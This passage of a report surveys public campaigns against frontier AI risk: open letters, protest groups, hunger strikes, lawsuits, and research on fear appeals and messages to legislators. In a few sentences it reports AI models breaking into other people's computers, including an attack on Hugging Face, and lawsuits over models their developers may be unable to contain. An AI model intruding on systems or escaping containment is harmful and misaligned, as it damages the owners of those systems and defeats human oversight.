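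The statement's main weakness was that it didn't ask anyone to create an international agency for AI, with a budget and inspectors, like those for pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun again declined to sign and mocked what he called prophecies of doom. But soon after the release, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities. The statement led to invitations, summits and speeches, but no signatory company slowed its work as a result.

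In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn", including an end to agreements that forbid criticism and an anonymous way to report dangers. The letter had far fewer signatories than earlier statements, but its proposals were specific enough that a company could adopt them immediately.

### Royals, Bannon, unions and churches

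In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists supporters including Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former national security officials Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, and five Nobel laureates. Transformer discloses that the institute is a donor to its publisher.

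In the poll released with the statement, 30 per cent of American adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent wanted it proven safe and controllable first. Both groups agree on a ban today, but they would disagree about lifting it if someone offered that proof. The signatories may be divided in the same way.

The executives who had signed in 2023 did not sign this statement, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build. The White House was hostile to such warnings, and shortly before the release its AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. Russell, who signed it, replied that it only required adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers considered a threat to human survival.

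Russell's reply explains the principle well but does not fully answer Ball's objection, because the statement doesn't establish who would decide that the conditions had been met. Experts' estimates of the danger range from near zero to near certainty, so a strict reading of "consensus" could make the ban permanent, while a government eager to proceed could interpret the word loosely. "Buy-in" is no clearer, because support for a ban varies so much with the options a poll offers. No government has adopted the prohibition, though a US Senate bill has since included it.

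*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March and backed by a coalition of organisations, calls primarily for keeping humans in charge of AI, with restrictions on both its development and its use. The website displays the logos of about 40 supporting groups, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest American federation of unions), the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Only about a quarter of the groups focus mainly on the safety of advanced AI. None of them builds frontier models, so their endorsement did not commit any developer to anything.

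A group this broad will find it hard to agree on what to do first. Actors want control over digital copies of themselves, teachers worry about classrooms, and Pause AI, which also supports the declaration, wants to halt frontier development. The Seismic Foundation has endorsed it too, and its researchers hope that separate worries about AI can merge as they did in environmentalism. The "pro-human" label has spread. A photograph in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) shows Representative Don Beyer speaking behind a sign for the "Pro-Human Assembly 2026".

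### Company employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development carried out by AI. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no one yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown.

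The signature count was 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) reviewed a busy fortnight for open letters in *Open letters about AI development*. Signatories include Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's AI company was the one conspicuous absence. He also reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each company's workforce.

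| Company | Signatures | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

In total, about 4 per cent of these employees had signed. This share understates the letter's weight, because senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the average employee, but it is too small to suggest a workforce in revolt. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so the signatories were asking the government for something that their employers also wanted. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June.

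The wording attracted signatories with very different hopes. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing any stop. Ball, by then at OpenAI, also signed and called it negligent not to have a plan in case a slowdown became necessary.

Soares criticised the text clause by clause. He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 per cent chance of collapse or one above 90 per cent, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" was being used in two senses, since the public could take it to mean models that break out of tests and signatories could take it to mean machines that replace humanity. He would have asked for the option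 to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was more accurate and that the ambiguity was deliberate. But he thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories, and that no other text could have said more without losing support. Mowshowitz's choice makes sense if the letter was meant to prove to officials that concern is widespread, but Soares is right that it fell short if it was meant to tell the public how bad the danger might be.

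Within about a day, news coverage had largely lost the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down. ABC11 ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and Semafor wrote of industry leaders "joining calls for a pause". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

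Other critics suspected the motives behind the letter. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), O'Callahan, who signed it, answered that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He is probably right about them, but sincere people can still ask for rules that help their employer. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), by the conservative columnist Joel Thayer, rejects pacing and proposes turning AI away from self-improvement and towards medicine. This would still divert work from the activity that most worried the signatories.

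Opponents of restrictions use open letters too. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", 235 companies led by Microsoft published a defence of open models. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that open models let outside researchers find flaws. Willison notes that OpenAI later signed that letter as well. A company can consistently support both letters, but every powerful open release would make pacing harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

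The demand of July 2026 has had a mixed reception. Semafor reported that President Trump floated further controls on AI just after the letter came out. By mid-September he was calling the industry's fears "a hoax" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On 26 September he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported the same day, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two governments planned to start talks by November. These talks on AI safety are the nearest thing so far to the international effort that the signatories wanted, but they fall well short of providing tools to slow AI down.

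### Attention without a slowdown

| Statement | Demand | Prominent supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on safe and beneficial AI | Computer scientists, Hawking, Musk | About $7 million in grants within six months |
| March 2023 | Six-month pause on training beyond GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Wozniak | No pause |
| May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, heads of AI companies | Summits and speeches |
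| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until safe and accepted | Bannon, Rice, Prince Harry, Nobel laureates | No ban in force |
| March 2026 | Keep humans in charge of AI | Unions, churches, campaign groups | Wider coalition |
| July 2026 | Build tools for pacing development | Amodei, Pachocki, over 1,000 other employees | US–China talks planned |

The 2015 grants are the clearest example of a demand being met, and they required no company to give anything up. The pause letter was the most precise of the six texts but did no better than vaguer ones, so precision alone cannot explain why other demands failed. Whether a demand succeeds seems to depend more on how much the companies and governments that must meet it would have to give up.

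The letters drew attention from a narrower audience than the headlines suggest. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a cause of extinction rose by only a few points after each of the two 2023 statements, and some of that rise may have been due to ChatGPT, which was spreading in the same months. The letters probably had more effect on journalists, officials and AI companies' staff. They also supplied wording for later statements. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he took the word "pace" and most of his title from the letter he had signed in July.

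One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that letters from employees work when they put pressure on managers. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was back within days. The July 2026 signatories were a small minority of staff, made no threats and addressed a government that did not depend on them. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because they give officials political cover to act. The two views are compatible, since political cover only helps officials who already want to act.

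Letters also don't change the companies' incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Executives who sign a statement show that they would like a joint slowdown, but a rival who keeps racing still gains. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Sacks replied to the chief executives in September that they could slow down whenever they liked and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right about a company that acts alone, but competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked for a waiver for that reason.

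A conditional pledge would be stronger than any of the six texts. Each company would promise to limit its training once named rivals had made the same promise and inspectors could confirm it. No frontier company made such a promise in any of these letters. Altman's same-day promise in September to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is a modest precedent. But letting inspectors in is a much smaller concession than slowing down, so rivals might be less willing to match a pledge on training.

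## Campaign groups, protests and lawsuits

Campaign groups ask supporters to go beyond signing open letters, for example by marching or risking arrest. The groups disagree about what to demand. Some want a temporary halt to frontier AI, and others want a ban on superintelligence. One group behind several of the London marches is mostly concerned with data centres, surveillance and other harms that people can already see.

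### Who wants a pause and who wants a ban

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the spring of 2023. The group wants an international halt to the development of more powerful general AI until such systems are safe and under democratic control. Its volunteers hold legal marches, hand out leaflets and lobby politicians. Stop AI, a smaller group founded in the San Francisco area in 2024, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members break the law openly but nonviolently, mostly by blocking the doors of AI companies.

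ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere and works mainly through private meetings. According to its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, its staff have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. The Future of Life Institute campaigns through open letters, polls and grants, including grants to online creators who cover AI risk. It is unusually rich for a campaign group because in 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens then valued at about $665 million.

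The British group Pull the Plug wants democratic oversight and regulation of AI. The call to action in its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* covers misinformation, copyright, privacy and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. The group raises money through a crowdfunding site.

| Group | Main demand | Main method | Indication of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Pause until AI is safe and under democratic control | Legal protest, lobbying | Tens of thousands of UK sign-ups in September 2026 |
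| Stop AI | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Blockades, hunger strike | Just over 100 people at its November 2026 protest |
| ControlAI | Prohibition of superintelligence | Briefing lawmakers, media work | Over 125 supporters among UK lawmakers |
| Future of Life Institute | Prohibition until safe and publicly accepted | Open letters, polls, grants | $665 million gift in 2021 |
| Pull the Plug | Regulation of present harms and data centres | Marches, local groups | Hundreds on its December 2026 march |

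PauseAI's pause has no end date, and the Future of Life Institute's prohibition would end if its conditions were met, so the two demands are closer in practice than the words "pause" and "ban" suggest. Both differ much more from Pull the Plug's programme, since a government could regulate data centres strictly and still let companies build superintelligence.

### From two people to a march on Downing Street

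PauseAI's first protests in 2023 were tiny. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, quotes Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, on the group's first picket outside Google DeepMind's London office: "There were just the two of us." By June 2025, PauseAI could draw about 60 people to a protest at the same company, where they staged a mock trial of Google for releasing a model before publishing the safety information it had promised.

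In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London, Trazzi for about one week and Sheremet for about two. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Hassabis didn't make that pledge during the strike, and no open letter has obtained a similar one. The strikes did get international news coverage, although the three men had no budget.

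On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of AI companies in London's King's Cross in a protest organised by PauseAI and Pull the Plug.

Jacob Coxon's resignation brought in many new supporters. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, and on 15 September members protested at the gates of Downing Street. The group also demonstrated in Berlin, which Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) describes as one of the first rallies of its kind in Germany. Three days later protesters marched on OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco to demand an emergency response to the AI race. Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026) called them "a small but vocal contingent", though the title shows she had little sympathy for them.

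Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that more than 100 people gathered outside the company's headquarters and that police arrested four, including Reichstadter, for blocking the entrance. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors.

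Police also arrested at least four people at the Nasdaq site in New York that day. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) describes the protests in both cities as about AI risk. But Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, found that the New York organisers were worried about pension funds having to buy into a bubble, and that others objected to military uses of Anthropic's models. Counting all "anti-AI protesters" as people afraid of extinction would therefore overstate how many hold that fear.

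Two London marches followed, both from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. PauseAI held the first on 21 November. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reporting from the march in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, put attendance in the hundreds. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts it at around 1,000 and adds that PauseAI called the march its largest rally yet, so the higher figure may come from the organisers.

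Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion held the March Against the Machines on 5 December. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026), a report for the left-wing paper Socialist Worker, describes giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg and 35 people who came by coach from north Devon, where a company wants to build a large data centre. A local councillor on the march was worried about water after a summer of drought. The company says its cooling system would not drain local supplies.

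| Date | Place | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | About 60 |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | About 300 |
| 18 September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, San Francisco | "Small" (Eastman) |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100 (Pho) |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | Hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı); around 1,000 (Mills) |
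| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | Hundreds (Murden, Mills) |

If 1,000 people marched on 21 November, attendance at PauseAI's London marches more than tripled in nine months. If "hundreds" meant 400, attendance barely grew, despite a widely read warning about extinction from AI. Tens of thousands of people, so at least 20,000, joined online in September. Even by the higher attendance figure, at most one in twenty of them could have marched in November.

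The few who do come can be extremely committed. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI because she thinks AI could cause extinction within two years. The Berlin activist in Walsroder Zeitung's article gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics.

### What protests have achieved elsewhere

Protest can make news and help sympathisers find each other. It can also show officials how much people care about AI risk, since protesters give up their time, for example by spending a cold Saturday outside Downing Street. Politicians learn little about this from a poll finding that 63 per cent of adults see a risk from AI.

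The effects of protests are hard to measure because big protests happen where a cause is already popular. In "Do Political Protests Matter?" (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues addressed this problem by using rainfall on 15 April 2009, when supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country. Rain kept people at home in some places, and after allowing for how likely rain was in each place, whether it rained that day was a matter of chance. Where it stayed dry, the movement was stronger afterwards and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections. The researchers estimated that each extra protester led to between 7 and 14 extra Republican votes.

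If a thousand marchers each had the same effect as a Tea Party protester, they would move at most 14,000 votes, or about 20 in each of Britain's 650 constituencies. This is probably an overestimate, because the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters, friendly television coverage and a major party ready to adopt its demands, while voters who fear AI have no obvious party to vote for.

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 in "Agenda Seeding" (2020). Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in presidential elections. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 per cent towards the Republicans. Non-violence worked best when the police or white mobs attacked the marchers, because the pictures showed the injustice the marchers described. AI protesters have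 no comparable pictures, and the four people police arrested at Anthropic got a ticket and a court date.

### Whether a radical wing helps the moderates

Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look reasonable, or they might discredit everyone who worries about extinction. Social scientists call this influence of radical groups on the rest of a movement the radical flank effect, and experiments mostly find that it helps moderate groups. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it on 2,772 people in "Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions" (2022). Participants who read about a climate or animal rights group with radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

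Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The increase was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil, but the study had no control group, so the 2.6-point rise could have other causes.

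For AI, the benefit depends on the public knowing that there are two groups. Most people can probably tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil, but few are likely to have heard of either PauseAI or Stop AI. A viewer who sees "anti-AI protesters" led away in handcuffs may associate both groups with the arrests. People may also support an organisation without supporting its policy. Wasow's results suggest that a movement can lose the argument over policy once news coverage focuses on violence.

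### Threats and violence

In November 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders. The group said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds. It also said his remarks renouncing non-violence had raised fears that he would get a weapon and use it against AI company staff. Stop AI warned the police, and OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of AI's danger to humanity and advocated killing AI executives. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that the suspect had posted on its public chat server but had no role in the group. Such acts can also have other motives. Days earlier, someone had fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis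 councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers".

Critics say that talk of imminent extinction invites attacks like the one on Altman's house. They argue that if a handful of executives really are about to kill everyone, stopping them by force looks like self-defence. They often quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, in which he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky replies that he was describing how states might enforce a treaty, and that private violence would fail because attacking one company leaves its rivals at work and discredits the people asking for the treaty.

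Very few believers turn to violence, but the 27 per cent of registered voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely represent more than 40 million Americans. If one in ten million of them became violent, there would be four or five attackers. The critics are therefore right that a warning heard by so many people carries some risk of violence. That risk is a good reason to discourage violence explicitly and to report members who threaten it, as Stop AI did. It is a poor reason for someone who believes the warning to keep quiet, because any claim that powerful people are causing mass death carries the same risk, even when the claim is correct.

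### The lawsuit against frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The marchers had asked governments to do the same. The non-profits also want to bar AI systems from researching more capable systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The best-known plaintiff is Public Citizen, a consumer group. The others are the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

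The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices and lets private parties ask for a court order, though not for damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- building AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
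- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the whole community shares.

A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Their argument has some support, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on similar grounds.

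Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Executives who gave a high p(doom) to sound candid or to impress investors may now have to explain it in court.

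The plaintiffs still have a hard case to win. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. No statute forbids building superintelligence, and Californian judges can decline cases under this law that would require them to settle complex policy questions. The break-ins of 2026 are a stronger basis for suing because they have already happened. But a judge could order better containment to prevent more of them, without restricting development.

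California's attorney general took that narrower approach days later, when he sued OpenAI under the same law over the attack on Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack the foreseeable result of careless testing. That claim is easier to prove than a coming catastrophe, but it gives a judge much less reason to halt the whole industry.

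CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) describes a suit with the opposite complaint, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown.

A day after the non-profits sued, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. But the suit had already brought their campaign headlines, a week after an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. The plaintiffs seem to have thought about their message. The full headline of Public Citizen's press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could demand internal emails, which would help show whether executives believe their own warnings.

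Litigation may have contributed to a pause in AI training, which no march or letter has achieved. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards. The judge had not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November. OpenAI was also dealing with the consequences of its models' break-ins and with calls for a slowdown from its own chief scientist, so the lawsuit may have been only one of several reasons for the pause.

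## What individuals are asked to do and whether it works

Most people who hear that AI could kill everyone will never march on Downing Street or sue an AI company. Campaigners also ask people to do smaller things, such as emailing a senator, and sometimes much larger ones, such as changing careers. Fear is more likely to lead people to act if they think something they can do will help.

### Fear with and without a remedy

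A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people do. The best-known account of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes its two steps. People first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). A driver who believes both puts the phone away, but one who doubts either may reduce his fear without reducing the danger, for example by deciding that he can text safely.

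The main test of such theories is a meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015). It pooled results from 248 samples in 127 articles, according to PsyPost's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen person who had seen the frightening message would score higher than one who had seen a milder message or none about 58 times in 100. The effect was 0.43 for messages that told people an action would work or that they could manage it, and 0.21 for messages that did not.

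Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals persuaded people a little even when they offered no remedy, and found no support for the claim that such appeals backfire. Earlier, Witte and Allen (2000) found in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. Both findings can be true, because a message may make some people defensive and still persuade more people than it repels.

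Most of this research is about health, and much of it does not measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured what people did. In that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

AI also differs from texting or tetanus in a way that matters for Witte's model. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, but an email to a senator protects nobody unless many other people write too and the government responds. People can easily send the email, but it is much harder for them to believe that it will help.

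Jacob Coxon's critics complained that he offered the public no remedy. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) asked, "So what do we do about it?", repeating a question from a friend who covers the arts. She noted that Coxon's main request was for other AI researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". He had also raised the possibility of a temporary ban, which television viewers cannot impose themselves.

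If the health research carries over, Coxon's warning probably moved fewer people to act than it could have, though it is unlikely to have discouraged action on balance. In his defence, researchers are better placed than viewers to change what AI companies do. Some other people also told worried readers to call their legislators, and PauseAI UK gained many new supporters.

### From a click to a lawmaker's office

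Campaign groups have made contacting a lawmaker easy. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* asks for one to three minutes of a visitor's time. Visitors select their location and choose an email, a letter or a phone call. For Americans, ControlAI generates a message and sends it to their senators on their behalf. For people in Britain, it drafts an email asking their MP to sign its campaign statement.

Other groups offer similar tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* lets people edit the message and forwards them any reply. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* also covers state officials, and adapts the email to the issues a visitor selects. These tools seem to remove the fear of getting it wrong. *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK* says PauseAI UK's tool made contacting an MP "shockingly smooth" for its author, who had never done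 it before and found the idea daunting.

Staff in an American lawmaker's office log each constituent's message, sort it by subject, add it to a tally and brief the lawmaker, according to ModernAction's *Answer what matters*. The lawmaker may therefore see only a number. Software may soon do more of the sorting. The US House of Representatives' *Hackathon Report 2024* (2025) includes a proposal to use AI to categorise and prioritise constituents' messages.

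Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, gives the group's results up to January 2026, and ControlAI has since published higher figures.

| ControlAI's count | December 2024 to January 2026 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to lawmakers | 160,000+ | 195,000+ |
| People who sent them | 30,000+ | – |
| Lawmakers briefed | 200+ | 400+ |
| UK lawmakers who support the campaign | 110+ | 125+ |
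| Canadian lawmakers who support a campaign | – | 30+ |

The number of messages makes the campaign look bigger than it is, because each person sent about five on average. An American who writes once to each of their two senators and their representative has already sent three.

ControlAI tells visitors that lawmakers support its campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". By the best available estimate, that part is small. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, estimates that more than 10,000 British emails led directly to between 5 and 10 of the campaign's 125 signatures by May 2026. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare, so they had little reason to understate the emails' effect.

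That works out at one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email takes two minutes, volunteers spend between 33 and 67 hours per signature, which is a reasonable amount of time for a legislator's public support. Meetings look far more productive, because about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. One briefing would be about as effective as 500 to 1,000 emails.

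But a politician who agrees to a meeting about superintelligence is probably more open to the subject than one who ignores the invitation, so the briefing may have less effect than it appears to. Emails may also help secure meetings, and an estimate of their direct effect leaves this out. ControlAI could test the effect of briefings by choosing at random which lawmakers to approach first, and the effect of emails by choosing at random which constituencies' subscribers to ask to send them.

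### What field experiments say about constituents' messages

Political scientists have run such tests on other subjects. In "Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?" (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state legislators in the study the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. ModernAction, which promotes its own advocacy tool, cites the experiment as a reason to write to legislators. The experiment shows that legislators respond to opinion in their districts when they know it, but a poll is better evidence of that opinion than emails from people who chose to write.

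"Call Your Legislator" (2015), by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole, reports an experiment closer to what campaigners ask for. Constituents phoned a randomly chosen group of Michigan state legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found that emails about smoke-free workplaces also changed legislators' votes.

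These results are encouraging for anyone considering calling a legislator, but they come from state legislatures, where a member hears from far fewer people than a US senator does, and from bills that were about to come to a vote. A legislator asked for a worldwide ban on superintelligence has nothing as definite to do as vote on a bill. "The Limits of Lobbying", by Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, also reports four field experiments in two state legislatures that found no effect from lobbying.

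The wording of a message seems to matter. ModernAction reports that 92 per cent of staff think individualised messages influence undecided lawmakers, compared with 56 per cent for form letters. This is staff opinion, which nobody checked against votes, but it is still a good reason to rewrite the text a tool suggests, name a bill and explain a personal concern.

AI may reduce this advantage. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators, some written by people and some by the language model GPT-3. The legislators answered those written by GPT-3 almost as often as those written by people. If staff come to assume that software wrote every thoughtful email, a phone call or a visit will be stronger evidence that someone cares.

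### Petitions, groups and conversations

Signing a petition takes even less effort than sending an email, so it is a weaker signal to a lawmaker. Two days after Coxon resigned, an American started a Resistbot petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, urging senators to co-sponsor Bernie Sanders's bill. It got 645 signatures. Another Resistbot petition, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, which names Coxon, got 233. Together, the two petitions got about one signature for every 190,000 views of his post. Even allowing for repeat views and signatures elsewhere, the ratio gives an idea of how rarely attention leads to even a small action.

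In Britain, a petition on Parliament's website gets a written reply from the government at 10,000 signatures and is considered for debate at 100,000. Elsewhere, a petition's main value may be the list of supporters it creates, and the value of that list depends on whether they go on to do more. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza found in "The Nature of Slacktivism" (2014) that people who made a small gesture of support in private were more willing to help afterwards, but those who made it in public were not, perhaps because they had already shown others that they cared.

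PauseAI's *Take action* asks people to join the organisation and meet others nearby. ControlAI invites them to local chapters and promotes MicroCommit, which gives volunteers a task that takes about five minutes a week. The political scientist Hahrie Han compared strong and weak chapters of two American associations in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). The strong chapters gave members responsibility as well as tasks, and helped them build relationships with each other. This suggests that a chapter with regular meetings will keep people active longer than a stream of small online tasks, though Han didn't study AI groups.

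In *Feel powerless about AI risk* (2026), Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours first asks readers to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about their concerns. He argues that people learn from those they trust which opinions are reasonable. He also asks readers to post their views on social media, because he thinks bot farms are giving journalists and officials a false impression of what the public wants.

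An experiment on 61 million Facebook users supports the general point about friends. On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, a reminder to vote had no measurable effect on turnout by itself. Adding pictures of friends who had already voted raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, a small effect that adds up across a country. It is not known whether conversations about AI have a similar effect. Wilson found it difficult to persuade his own friends and family, who often answered that people had always feared new technology and the disasters had never happened. He had some success replying that nuclear weapons became less dangerous partly because people worried about them.

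### Money and boycotts

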